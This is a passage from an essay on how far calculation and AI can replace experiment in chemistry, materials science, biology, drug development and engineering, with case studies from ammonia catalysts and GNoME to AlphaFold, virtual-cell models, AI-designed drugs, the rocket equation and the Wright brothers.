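(K means degrees above absolute zero. Room temperature is about 295 K.)

The first of these involved some luck. The experimenters were squeezing ordinary hydrogen sulfide, H₂S, which theorists had predicted would superconduct at about 80 K. Under pressure it turned into H₃S, which a different group had just predicted would superconduct at a much higher temperature. CaH₆ took ten years to make.

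These compounds suited calculation unusually well. They contain only two elements and have small repeating units, and their superconductivity comes from a mechanism physicists have understood since 1957. Theorists still cannot reliably calculate the temperature at which the copper oxides that Bednorz and Müller discovered become superconducting. The table also shows only successes. Theorists have predicted hundreds of superconducting compounds of this type, and experimenters have made only a small fraction of them.

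### The search for an ammonia catalyst

Farmers need ammonia for fertiliser, and early in the twentieth century chemists wanted to make it from nitrogen in the air. One molecule of nitrogen and three of hydrogen form two of ammonia. Chemists knew from the theory of heat that high pressure would favour ammonia, because four molecules become two, and that low temperature would too, because the reaction gives off heat.

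Walther Nernst's heat theorem of 1906 made it possible to calculate how much ammonia would form at equilibrium from heat measurements alone. According to the Catalysis Society of Japan (2023), Fritz Haber had thought that making ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen was practically impossible, and he began to change his mind in 1908, after he and Robert Le Rossignol measured the equilibrium at 30 atmospheres. Nernst's formula matched Haber's measurements only after someone had accurately measured ammonia's heat capacity at high temperatures.

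None of this helped make the reaction faster. Nitrogen molecules are very hard to break apart, so the gases hardly react when cold, and heating them shifts the balance away from ammonia. Haber needed a catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction without being used up, and he could not work out from any theory which one to choose. He found by experiment that osmium and uranium worked well, and took the process to the chemical company BASF.

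Neither uranium nor osmium was suitable for a factory. Carl Bosch, who led the work at BASF, explained why in his Nobel lecture, *The development of the chemical high pressure method* (1932). Uranium was too sensitive to oxygen and water. Osmium turned into a vapour on contact with air and was scarce. Bosch put the world's supply at a few kilograms, while the chemist Ertl (2018) puts it at 80 kilograms.

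Bosch's colleague Alwin Mittasch therefore organised a search that had covered about 2,500 materials in some 6,500 trials by early 1912. Twenty-four small reactors ran day and night for years, and Bosch put the eventual number of tests at 20,000. The best early result came from a Swedish iron ore, which was surprising because pure iron worked poorly. The ore's impurities improved its performance, so the team began adding small amounts of other substances to iron. The result was iron with a little aluminium, calcium and potassium oxide. It is still in use "almost unchanged", according to the Max-Planck-Institut für Kohlenforschung's *Basic research at the highest level* (2025).

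The searchers had some idea of why the additives worked. BASF's 1910 patent already suggested that they form a fine skeleton that keeps the iron's surface from deteriorating, and Bosch later described this idea as broadly correct. But a full explanation took much longer. Ertl eventually worked out the steps by which nitrogen and hydrogen combine on iron, and won the 2007 Nobel Prize for this and related work. The Fritz Haber Institute's *Behind the scenes of ammonia synthesis* (2025) describes continuing research into how the additives affect one another.

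The reactor caused as much trouble as the catalyst. Bosch's first two large steel tubes burst after 80 hours. He suspected nitrogen, because the literature described a brittle compound of nitrogen and iron, but chemical analysis found none in the steel. Under a microscope, he saw that the part of the steel containing carbon had disappeared. Hot hydrogen was seeping into the walls and removing the carbon that made them strong. He solved the problem by lining the tubes with soft iron, which didn't have to bear the pressure, and drilling small holes in the outer steel so that the hydrogen could escape. The first plant opened in September 1913, according to BASF's *Fertilizer out of thin air*.

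Chemists today could shorten the search. In 2005 a Danish group used DFT to calculate how fast a ruthenium catalyst makes ammonia, and came within a factor of 3 to 20 of the measured rate. That is accurate enough to discard most of the poor metals. But the catalyst already existed, and the group needed electron microscope measurements of the size of its ruthenium particles. Mittasch's problem was harder, because he needed a mixture of several substances that would keep working for months.

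### Learning from calculations

Neural networks can replace much of the calculation. Researchers use DFT to calculate the energies of many arrangements of atoms, then train a network to predict the energy from the arrangement. The network can then estimate the energies of new arrangements thousands of times faster than DFT.

*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google DeepMind's GNoME predicted 2.2 million crystal structures. A neural network picked out promising crystals, density functional theory (DFT) calculations checked them, and researchers used the results to train the next version of the network. At first DFT confirmed fewer than 6% of the network's choices as stable, but after six rounds it confirmed more than 80%. The network's typical error in predicting energy fell to about 0.25 kcal/mol per atom.

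That error is the difference between the network and DFT, not between the network and a real crystal. titotal makes this objection to learned models in general, since a network trained on DFT inherits its mistakes. Researchers can answer it by training on more accurate calculations. A Microsoft group did this in 2025 with a network that supplies the unknown part of the DFT formula, and its errors for small molecules were close to 1 kcal/mol. Researchers can also train on measurements, as the makers of AlphaFold did for protein shapes, so that the network learns regularities nobody has managed to calculate.

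Stephen Wolfram raises a more general doubt in *Can AI Solve Science?*, arguing that many systems are "computationally irreducible", meaning there is no quicker way to find out what they will do than to follow every step. His examples are cellular automata, rows of coloured cells that change according to a simple rule about their neighbours. He trained a network with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of one automaton. It predicted the simple parts of the pattern well, but was only vaguely right about the complicated parts.

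Simulating every movement of the atoms is impractical for most of chemistry. Each step of such a simulation covers about a millionth of a billionth of a second, so even at 1,000 steps a second, simulating one second of real time would take about 32,000 years. Merchant and colleagues note that simulations using density functional theory usually cover less than a billionth of a second and a few hundred atoms.

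But Wolfram also says that every irreducible system has "pockets" in which shortcuts exist, and chemists mostly work in these pockets. They can usually find a reaction's rate from the height of the energy barrier, without following each collision. The Woodward–Hoffmann rules are an even better shortcut. Learned models are a way to find more shortcuts, and one small network's failure on a deliberately awkward system is weak evidence about how many remain. Wolfram is probably right that some questions have no shortcut, but we can't tell from his argument which questions in chemistry these are.

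### Predicted crystals and real ones

In DFT calculations, a crystal counts as stable if no other combination of compounds with the same ingredients has lower energy. By this test, 381,000 of GNoME's crystals remained stable when compared with one another as well as with known crystals. Other researchers had independently made 736 of the structures. When Merchant and colleagues rechecked the crystals of two or three elements with a more accurate form of DFT, 16% no longer passed.

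Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, looked at the list as experimental chemists. More than 18,000 entries contained radioactive elements that exist only in tiny quantities. All ten entries they picked at random closely resembled known crystals. Their main objection was that many entries had very similar metals in separate, regular positions, when in a real crystal they would almost certainly be mixed at random.

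This mistake comes from ignoring temperature. DFT calculations usually describe a crystal at absolute zero, where only energy matters, but chemists make most crystals in a furnace, where heat favours disorder. If two elements share a set of positions equally, mixing them at random lowers the free energy by RT ln 2, or about 1.8 kcal/mol for each shared position at 1,000°C. Predicted crystals are often more stable than their competitors by less than 1 kcal/mol per atom.

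Disorder was also central to the dispute over the A-Lab, a robot laboratory in Berkeley, California. In 2023 its makers reported that in 17 days it had made 41 new materials out of 58 attempted. Robots mixed and heated powders, and software identified the products from the way they scattered X-rays. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that none of the materials was new. About two thirds were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted crystals. Ordered and disordered versions can scatter X-rays almost identically, and the software analysis hadn't properly accounted for disorder.

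In *Author Correction*, the A-Lab team (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues) maintains that the laboratory made 36 of its targets and calls four others inconclusive. But the team explains that "new" had meant new to the prediction system, "not necessarily new to science", which concedes the most important point. *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance* (2025) reports that an automatic search of a database of known crystals found close matches for all the disputed materials within seconds. Checking the existing record more carefully could therefore have prevented much of the mistake without any more laboratory work.

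A newer test is more informative, because people made the materials and examined them individually. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, chose 34 three-element compounds that large databases listed as stable or nearly stable. They tried to make each one by melting its ingredients together with an electric arc. Eight formed the predicted crystal or a closely related one. Of those eight, three were already in the literature and only three were completely new. Most of the others produced disordered crystals or mixtures of other substances. The team tried only this method, so some of the failed compounds might form by another.

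The databases often disagreed as well. Of the 31 compounds that appeared in more than one, 14 were stable according to one database and unstable according to another. Results also varied widely among earlier groups that made their own predictions, from 15 successes in 16 attempts within a well-understood family of compounds to none in 15 among certain sulfides and selenides.

Di Gianluca and colleagues also found a much better way to predict which compounds would form. A network trained on known compounds estimated from the chemical formula alone how likely each crystal was to be disordered. Another learned model checked whether the atoms would return to their places after a small push. Eleven of the 34 compounds passed both tests and were listed as stable in one of the main databases. Eight of those 11 formed, and none of the other 23 did. The team worked out this filter from the same 34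 results, so it may do worse on new compounds, but it suggests that better use of existing knowledge could prevent many wasted experiments.

### Robot laboratories

Robots can also speed up the remaining experiments. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that the A-Lab now works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. An AI system interprets each result and proposes the next experiment, but people still decide what to investigate, check the findings and deal with faults such as a jammed rack.

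Language models can now write instructions for such robots, but carrying them out is harder. R&D World, a trade magazine, describes a system called AutoLabs that turns a chemist's plain-English request into commands for laboratory equipment. Its developers tested it on five experiments of increasing difficulty, and the physical robot completed two of them.

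## Why has biology depended so heavily on experiment?

Cells are made of molecules, so everything that makes chemistry hard to calculate makes biology hard to calculate too. But even someone who could calculate all of chemistry couldn't work out a giraffe's anatomy from first principles, because much of it is an accident of evolution. One nerve to the giraffe's voice box leaves the brain, runs down the neck, loops around an artery near the heart and runs back up, a detour of several metres. In fish, the matching nerve takes a direct route to the gills. As the giraffe's ancestors evolved longer necks, the nerve stayed hooked around the artery and got longer. Someone who knew fish anatomy and the theory of evolution might have predicted the detour, but they would have been relying on other people's dissections of fish.

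Organisms also have many parts that affect one another. Humans have about 20,000 genes that code for proteins, which makes 200 million pairs and 1.3 trillion groups of three. Changing the same gene can also have different effects in a liver cell and a neuron.

Biologists also have to measure many numbers that they can't derive from a general law. Physicists had to measure the electron's charge only once, but enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, each work at their own rate, from less than one reaction a second to about a million. Evolution set these rates, and chemists can rarely calculate them accurately.

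Even a measured value may not hold elsewhere. In Timmerman Report's *AI in Drug R&D* (2026), the columnist David Shaywitz points out that two laboratories can run what looks like the same experiment on the same type of cell and get different results, because a detail that seemed irrelevant turns out to matter.

### Predictions that came true

Biologists can also reason from evolution. Natural selection tends to preserve structures that help an organism reproduce, so an elaborate structure probably has, or once had, a use.

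In January 1862 Charles Darwin received an orchid from Madagascar whose nectar lay at the bottom of a tube about 29 centimetres long. The orchid needed an insect to carry its pollen, so Darwin concluded that Madagascar must have a moth with a tongue 25 to 28 centimetres long. Alfred Russel Wallace measured a 19-centimetre tongue on an African moth in the British Museum, and wrote in 1867 that naturalists should look for Darwin's moth as confidently as astronomers had looked for Neptune. In 1903 two entomologists described the moth as a variety of the African species Wallace had measured. Nobody reported seeing it feed from the orchid until the 1990s.

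Richard Alexander, an American biologist, made a more surprising prediction in lectures in the mid-1970s. Ants and termites live in colonies where a few individuals breed and the rest help, and nobody knew of a mammal that did the same. Alexander asked what conditions would favour such colonies and concluded that they needed a safe nest that could expand, with plenty of food close by. He suggested that such a mammal would be a burrowing rodent that ate large tubers and lived under hard tropical soil. A mammal specialist in one audience told him that he had described the naked mole-rat. Zoologists had known of the animal since 1842, but not how it bred. Jennifer Jarvis, who kept captive colonies in South Africa, reported in 1981 that only one female in each colony had young. *The naked truth*, a review of myths about the species, notes that fewer than 1% of naked mole-rats in laboratory studies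 ever bred. It also notes that some biologists refuse to class the species with ants because it has no fixed castes.

Francis Crick based his adaptor hypothesis of 1955 on chemistry. He saw that the bases had the wrong shapes and chemical properties to tell similar amino acids apart. This counted against the idea, held by Gamow and then by many biologists, that amino acids fitted directly into the genetic material. Crick proposed that each amino acid is first attached to a small adaptor molecule, which then recognises the right bases. Within about three years, biochemists in Boston who had not read Crick's note found the adaptors, which were much larger than he had expected. Crick's comma-free code, an equally clever proposal from the same period, turned out to be wrong.

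Darwin, Alexander and Crick each predicted that something with a particular function must exist. None of them could have predicted the moth's wing pattern, the size of a mole-rat colony or the sequence of an adaptor, because reasoning from function reveals little about such details.

Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley did predict numbers, but they began with their own measurements. They studied the squid's giant nerve fibre, which is thick enough to take a wire down the middle. An electronic circuit held the voltage across the fibre's membrane steady while they measured the current, and by removing sodium from the surrounding seawater they could separate the sodium current from the potassium current. In 1952 they described the potassium current as

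current = g n⁴ (V − E)

Here V is the voltage, E is the voltage at which potassium stops flowing, g is the greatest possible conductance, and n is a number between 0 and 1 that rises and falls at rates that depend on the voltage. Similar equations described the sodium current and a small leak. Their model had about twenty constants, nearly all fitted to the squid data.

The pair then calculated how an impulse travels along the fibre, which they hadn't used in the fitting. Huxley spent weeks on this with a hand-cranked calculator. The predicted speed was 18.8 metres per second, and the measured speed was 21.2. The equations also hinted at a mechanism, because n⁴ would be expected if four independent parts all had to be in position before potassium could pass. Biologists later found that the potassium channel does have four such parts. But Hodgkin and Huxley had chosen the fourth power because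 it fitted the curve, and they warned readers not to take the mechanism too literally.

### The double helix

James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA in early 1953 by building models, without doing any experiments on DNA themselves. Nearly all the X-ray evidence came from Rosalind Franklin and her student Raymond Gosling at King's College London, who photographed the patterns X-rays made when DNA fibres scattered them. Maurice Wilkins showed Watson one of their photographs without Franklin's knowledge, and Crick read further measurements in a report to the Medical Research Council.

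| Evidence | What it implied |
|---|---|
| An X-shaped pattern of spots | The molecule is a helix |
| A repeat every 3.4 nanometres | The length of one full turn |
| A strong reflection at 0.34 nanometres | Flat bases stacked ten to a turn |
| The symmetry of the drier form of DNA | Two chains running in opposite directions |
| The water that DNA takes up | The phosphates, which attract water, are on the outside |
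| Erwin Chargaff's chemical analyses | As much A as T, and as much G as C |

These facts did not settle how the bases were arranged. Watson was using textbook diagrams that showed some of the bases in the wrong chemical form until Jerry Donohue, a chemist who shared the office, corrected him. Using cardboard models of the correct forms, Watson noticed that an A-T pair had the same shape as a G-C pair. This pairing explained Chargaff's ratios and allowed a regular helix with the bases in any order. It also suggested how DNA is copied, since each chain determines the other.

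Good reasoners without these data did worse. Watson and Crick's first model, in 1951, had three chains with the phosphates in the middle, and Franklin rejected it as soon as she saw it because it left too little room for water. Linus Pauling, who had worked out the main helix in proteins by building models, published a similar three-chain structure for DNA in February 1953. He had relied on old X-ray photographs that mixed two forms of DNA. He also made a chemical mistake that more careful reasoning would have caught, since DNA is an acid and his molecule would not have been.

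Without Franklin's photographs, a very good chemist might still have thought of DNA's base pairs from Chargaff's ratios, which were in print by 1950, but the idea would have been one guess among several. Franklin's notes show that by late February 1953 she had herself concluded that DNA had two chains, so there was more than one route from the data to the answer. Watson and Crick wrote that their double helix was unproved until it had been checked against more exact results.

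### AlphaFold

A protein's chain of amino acids folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. In the early 1960s Christian Anfinsen showed that an unfolded enzyme can refold by itself in a test tube, so the sequence of amino acids must be enough to determine the shape. Calculating the shape from physics proved extremely hard, and for decades biologists found shapes mainly by crystallising proteins and scattering X-rays off them, which could take years for a single protein.

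Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved the problem for single proteins in 2020. In a blind contest on structures that experimenters had found but not yet published, its median error in the position of the protein's backbone was 0.096 nanometres, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best entry had a median error of 0.28 nanometres.

AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape without simulating how it folds. It starts by collecting related sequences from many species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often survives only alongside a matching mutation in the other, so positions that change together are probably close together. A neural network combines these hints into estimates of how every pair of amino acids is arranged, checks that the estimates are consistent with one another (if A is near B and B is near C, A can't be far from C), and places the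 atoms. It then feeds the result back in and refines it.

DeepMind trained the network on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971 with seven. The first protein structure was solved in 1958, so collecting them took about sixty years. Replacing them would cost about $17 billion, at a common estimate of roughly $100,000 per structure. The network also used protein sequences from decades of separate work on genomes, and DeepMind found that its accuracy dropped sharply for proteins with fewer than about 30 known related sequences.

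Several things remain difficult:

- **Flexible regions.** AlphaFold 2 was confident about only 58% of the amino acids in human proteins. Many of the rest belong to stretches that have no fixed shape.
- **Proteins with two shapes.** In 2024 researchers at the US National Institutes of Health tested versions of AlphaFold on seven proteins that switch between shapes and were not in the training data. The switch appeared in the predictions for only one, after about 280,000 attempts.
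- **Small mutations.** AlphaFold 2 often predicts the normal shape for a protein with a mutation that would in reality unfold it.
- **Antibodies.** An antibody and its target have no long shared history of matching mutations, and even AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, often put them together wrongly.

Some people credit AlphaFold's success to machine reasoning, and others to decades of laboratory work. Shaywitz leans towards the second view. He calls AlphaFold a magnificent achievement in a field that was unusually favourable because it had many reliable answers to learn from and information that carries over between distantly related species.

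The strongest evidence for the first view is that DeepMind's predictions improved greatly with data that everyone had. Its median score on the hardest proteins rose from about 59 to 87 out of 100 between the prediction contests of 2018 and 2020, while the archive of protein structures grew by only about a fifth, so better methods must account for most of the improvement. A later reconstruction of AlphaFold achieved most of the original's accuracy with about 10,000 protein chains, less than a tenth of the usual training data. The archive reached that size around 1999, so a much better reasoner might have needed twenty fewer years of crystallography. It would still have lacked most of the protein sequences, which came later.

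Both views are therefore partly right. DeepMind succeeded where others with the same archive hadn't because its methods were clever, but the archive made success possible in 2020. The method hasn't transferred easily to problems without such an archive because it depends on one.

### Predicting what a cell will do

One such problem is how a cell responds to a change in one of its genes. Biologists turn a gene up or down and measure the activity of thousands of others. A "virtual cell" is a model that predicts the result without running the experiment.

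Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven neural networks with very simple methods. Five of the networks were foundation models, large networks that had already learned from the gene activity of huge numbers of cells. One test used an experiment on leukaemia cells in which biologists had increased the activity of 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes. The networks trained on the results for all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the results for the other pairs. The simple method combined the effects of the two single genes. For example, if increasing either gene alone halved the activity of a third gene, the method predicted that increasing both would cut it to a quarter. Every network predicted substantially less accurately than this method.

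Combining the effects of individual genes gives wrong predictions when the genes interact. The team found clear interactions in 5,035 of 124,000 possible cases, or about 4%. Biologists would most want a model for these cases, but no network found them better than a method that always predicts no change.

In another test, the networks had to predict the effect of altering a gene that had not been altered in their training data. None was consistently more accurate than simply predicting the average effect of altering the other genes. The most accurate method was a simple linear model trained on experiments that altered genes in a different type of cell. Training on unaltered cells helped only a little. This fits Pearl's distinction between seeing and doing, although the comparison used only four data sets, all from cancer cells.

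Later work mostly agrees. *Systema* found that simple averages did about as well as established models on ten data sets. Averages do well partly because cells respond to many changes in the same general way, and *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) warns that common scoring methods can reward a model for predicting this shared response. *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods on 25 data sets and found none that carried over consistently from one cell type to another. But a review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, considers the question open because foundation models do better on some newer measures.

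The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, has run two public contests. More than 1,200 teams submitted predictions to the first. The institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that the models still didn't consistently beat naive methods, and that nearly all had a higher average error across all genes than the baseline.

The second contest was harder. Entrants had to predict what would happen when experimenters reduced the activity of 300 genes in three unfamiliar types of cell. According to Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge*, they had data on the new cells in their normal state but none on how those cells responded to any change. They could also use data from experiments on other cells, which covered almost all of the 300 genes.

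According to DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), the top five teams all started from measured responses in other cells and adjusted them. The sequencing company Illumina won and credits its Billion Cell Atlas, a huge private collection of such measurements (Illumina, 2026). Second place went to two independent researchers without a laboratory, who had cleaned and combined 222 public data sets from 128 studies. Careful use of existing data can evidently produce strong results.

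The predictions were still poor in important respects. When the same gene was turned down in different cells, their responses had a similarity of 0.55, but ten leading models predicted 0.77 to 0.89. The models had learned what cells have in common but not how they differ. A typical change significantly affected 22 to 44 genes, but Illumina's model predicted about 500. DeepTech reports that David Burke, an adviser to Arc, thought the models added little to what scientists could get by looking up a measurement from another cell line.

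Google DeepMind published a more encouraging result on 1 December 2026. *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model trained on data from 564 million cells and then on experiments with 15,905 drugs, gene changes and other interventions. Repeated experiments never agree perfectly, so the team measured success against the best score that the noise would allow. CellGemma reached 49% of that score across 32 tests, compared with 33% for predicting the average response and 31% for the best earlier model of similar scope.

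The team also used CellGemma to look for ways to make thyroid cancer cells display more of a protein that engineered immune cells can attack. They screened 15,000 compounds and every gene by computer, then tested some of the model's suggestions in the laboratory. Some compounds increased the amount of the protein and helped the immune cells kill the cancer cells, though the effect varied between cell lines. A model that is right half the time can save a great deal of work if someone can check its suggestions.

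Observation is more useful for the related question of how a difference in DNA changes the activity of nearby genes. Biologists know that DNA sequence affects gene activity and not the other way round, so part of the causal question is already settled. In *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states*, Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues trained a DeepMind model on DNA sequences and measurements of gene activity in many types of human and mouse cell. At the same precision, the model found twice as many of the known causal differences as earlier models did.

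### Why most drugs fail

In drug development, even experiments on cells and animals often fail to predict how a drug will perform in people. Every drug that enters human trials has already worked in the laboratory, yet more than 90% fail. The trade group BIO calculated the success rate of each stage in the United States for 2011 to 2020. The last column applies those rates to 1,000 drugs.

| Stage | Share that succeed | Drugs left from 1,000 |
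|---|---|---|
| Phase 1: is it safe in a small group? | 52% | 520 |
| Phase 2: does it seem to work in patients? | 29% | 150 |
| Phase 3: does it work in a large trial? | 58% | 87 |
| Review by the regulator | 91% | 79 |

In a 2022 review of trials from 2010 to 2017, Duxin Sun and colleagues attributed 40 to 50% of failures to drugs that didn't work well enough and about 30% to side effects. Most of the rest were due to problems with how the body absorbed or broke down the drug, or to commercial reasons. Wang and colleagues explain that a drug often fails because changing its target doesn't alter the disease across different patients. This can happen even when chemists have designed an excellent molecule for that target.

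If half of drugs passed phase 2 instead of 29%, 136 out of 1,000 would reach the market instead of 79, with no other improvement. Shaywitz and his co-authors found that improving clinical success, especially around phase 2, would help most. But much AI work is on finding molecules that bind to a target, partly because researchers have the most data there.

The best-established way to choose better drug targets is to study people born with an unusual version of a gene. People with a broken copy of the gene PCSK9, for example, have low cholesterol and little heart disease, so drug companies could predict what a PCSK9 blocker would probably do before they had one. An analysis published in 2024 found that drugs with this kind of genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to succeed as those without it. Much of the relevant data already exists, so a good reasoner could use it without a laboratory.

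### Drugs designed with AI

Rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is the best-known test so far. The disease scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. The company Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule, which chemists then made and tested.

A phase 2a trial in China, published in June 2025, assigned 71 patients to a placebo group or one of three dose groups for 12 weeks. It mainly tested safety. Side effects were about as common with the drug as with the placebo, although some patients stopped taking the drug because of liver problems or diarrhoea. The researchers also measured how much air patients could force out of their lungs. This volume rose by an average of 98 millilitres (95% confidence interval 11 to 186) in the group that took the highest daily amount in a single dose. In the placebo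 group, it fell by an average of 20 millilitres (95% confidence interval from a fall of 116 to a rise of 76).

Those intervals imply a difference between the groups of about 119 millilitres, plus or minus 130. The drug may well work, but with about 18 patients in each group, chance could also explain the result. A larger trial is needed to tell which is true. McTiernan (2026), in *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial*, reported in July that the drug was moving to phase 3, and Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first patient's dose on 9 September.

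Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill designed with both physical simulation and machine learning, is further ahead. In December 2025 Takeda reported that the drug had succeeded in two phase 3 trials. But its target, TYK2, was already well known from human genetics, and another drug that acts on it was already on sale. Computation helped its designers find a better molecule, which is easier than finding out what causes a disease.

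Other drugs have failed where drugs usually do, in trials of whether they help patients. BenevolentAI's eczema cream, aimed at a target the company had picked with AI, was safe but didn't relieve symptoms in a phase 2 trial in 2023. Recursion, which uses AI to analyse images of cells, dropped a drug for malformed blood vessels in the brain in 2025, after longer follow-up didn't confirm early signs of benefit.

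In the most complete count, by Jayatunga and colleagues in 2024, 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had succeeded in phase 1, far above the usual rate, but only 4 of 10 had succeeded in phase 2. Ten drugs are too few to distinguish 40% from the usual 29%. The pattern makes sense if AI is already good at designing molecules that are safe and behave well in the body, but not yet much better than people at choosing which biological targets they should act on.

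Better predictions would also not remove the wait for results. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts biomedicine with mathematics, where a computer can often check a proposed answer immediately and at almost no cost. Insilico chose a molecule about 18 months after choosing TNIK. It first gave the drug to a person in 2021, and five years later the decisive trial has only just begun.

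## When can engineers design something without building and testing it?

Engineers have a big advantage over drug designers, whose drugs have to work in a body that nobody designed. An engineer can choose the parts, use materials already measured, and make everything stronger than it needs to be. Engineers can therefore sometimes work out from known physical laws what people could build, decades before anyone can build it. Eric Drexler, an American engineer who writes about nanotechnology, named this exploratory engineering. It can show that a machine is possible, but someone still has to find a design that works.

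### The rocket equation

Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a schoolteacher in the Russian town of Kaluga, produced the best-known example. In *Exploration of the Universe with Reaction Machines* (1903), he looked for a way to send instruments, and eventually people, beyond the atmosphere. He ruled out balloons because a small one would need a skin five times lighter than cigarette paper to reach even 27 kilometres. He also ruled out cannons. To climb 300 kilometres, a shell fired from a 300-metre barrel would have to gain, inside the barrel, all the speed that gravity takes away during the climb, so everything in the shell would feel about a thousand times its normal weight.

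That left rockets, which push themselves forward by throwing gas backwards. Each kilogram of gas adds a little speed, and it adds more as the rocket gets lighter. Tsiolkovsky added up these gains and found that

final speed = v ln(1 + F/R)

Here v is the speed of the exhaust relative to the rocket, F is the mass of the fuel (including the oxygen needed to burn it) and R is the mass of everything else. The equation leaves out gravity and air resistance, which engineers have to account for separately.

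He estimated v from the chemistry of burning hydrogen, which released more heat per kilogram than any other suitable reaction he knew. If all that heat became motion, the exhaust would leave at 5,700 metres per second. A rocket would then need three times its empty mass in fuel to reach roughly the speed of a satellite, and six times to leave the Earth for good.

Real engines don't do quite so well, because some of the energy stays in the exhaust as heat. A rocket going into low orbit also needs about 9,400 metres per second in total, of which about 1,500 goes on overcoming gravity and air resistance. Rearranging the equation gives the share of the rocket's take-off mass that has to be fuel:

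fuel share = 1 − e^(−9,400/v)

| Fuel | Typical exhaust speed (metres per second) | Fuel share | Left over from 100 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid hydrogen and oxygen | 4,400 | 88% | 12 tonnes |
| Kerosene and liquid oxygen | 3,300 | 94% | 6 tonnes |
| Gunpowder | 1,000 | 99.99% | 8 kilograms |

Fitting the tanks, engines and cargo of a 100-tonne rocket into twelve tonnes is difficult but possible, and dropping empty tanks on the way up makes it easier. Fitting them into the eight kilograms that gunpowder allows is impossible. So the equation showed that chemical fuels could take people into space, and that the liquid fuels were good enough but gunpowder was not. It didn't rule out every solid fuel, because later ones had exhaust speeds above 2,500 metres per second. In 1961 a four-stage American rocket that burned only solid fuel put a satellite into orbit.

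Tsiolkovsky knew how much he had left out, and wrote that a full solution would take a thousand times more work than he had done. He guessed correctly that a rocket could be steered with a plate in the exhaust and could use spinning discs to keep track of its direction, and German engineers used both methods in the V-2. But he also repeated a false report that iron becomes far stronger when it is very cold. He saw no special difficulty in liquefying hydrogen, but engineers didn't successfully fly a rocket that burned it until 1963.

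Much of the remaining work was testing. In the early 1960s the fuel in the F-1 engines for the American Moon rocket sometimes burned unevenly, causing pressure waves that could wreck an engine in less than a second. The engineers could not work out from theory which arrangement of fuel nozzles would prevent this. They set off small bombs inside running engines and kept changing the design until the waves died away, which took about 2,000 full-scale tests.

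Later engineers had all this experience to draw on and were still surprised. SpaceX's first three launches, between 2006 and 2008, failed. In the third, the lower stage kept pushing slightly after its engine shut down and bumped into the stage above. The leftover thrust was so weak that air pressure had hidden it in tests on the ground.

Arthur C. Clarke's proposal for communication satellites is a similar case. In 1945 Clarke, who later became famous for his science fiction, pointed out that a satellite above the equator would seem to hang still in the sky if it went round in exactly the time the Earth takes to turn. Newton's law gives the distance:

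r³ = GMT² / 4π²

M is the Earth's mass and T is the time it takes to rotate once, 86,164 seconds. This gives an orbital radius of 42,200 kilometres from the Earth's centre, and three satellites at that distance could relay radio signals to nearly the whole world. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), an essay from a research group that studies trends in AI, puts Clarke about 19 years ahead of his time.

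Clarke was right about the orbit but wrong about what the satellite would be like. He imagined a space station with living quarters and laboratories, and rockets bringing regular supplies to its crew. Syncom 3, the first satellite to stay above a fixed point on the equator, weighed about 40 kilograms and had no crew. Clarke could calculate the orbit from one law and a few well-known numbers, but he couldn't calculate how small electronics would become.

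### The Wright brothers' wind tunnel

Wilbur and Orville Wright had much less reliable science to work with. When they began designing gliders in 1899, engineers calculated lift from this formula:

lift = k × V² × A × c

V is the speed of the air and A is the area of the wing. The number c depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the wind, and k is the pressure of a one-mile-an-hour wind on a flat plate of one square foot. The brothers took c from tables by Otto Lilienthal, a German glider pioneer, and used 0.005 pounds for k. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission traces that figure to later writers' use of a paper John Smeaton published in 1759.

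The Wright brothers designed their 1901 glider to lift itself and a pilot, 250 pounds in all, in a 15-mile-an-hour wind. According to NASA, it could barely lift its own 100 pounds, and only at a much steeper angle. NASA's *1901 Bicycle Tests* puts the lift at a third of what they had predicted.

Part of the error came from k, the air pressure coefficient in the lift equation. The Wright brothers used their flights to calculate a value of 0.0033, very close to the modern 0.00326. But that correction lowers the predicted lift only to about two thirds of the original figure, so something else must have reduced the lift by a further half. Lilienthal's tables were correct for his own wings, which were short with curved outlines, but not for the Wrights' long, thin rectangular wings.

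Published values of k ranged from 0.0027 to 0.005, which might have made a careful reader suspicious. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (1901), Wilbur discusses a suggestion from Chanute, an engineer who advised the brothers, that the high figure came from experiments in natural wind and the low one from experiments in still air. But the brothers couldn't tell from reading which figures to trust. In *The Wright Brothers' Aeroplane* (1908), they recall that they began with complete faith in the published data and ended up unable to tell what was true in it from what was false.

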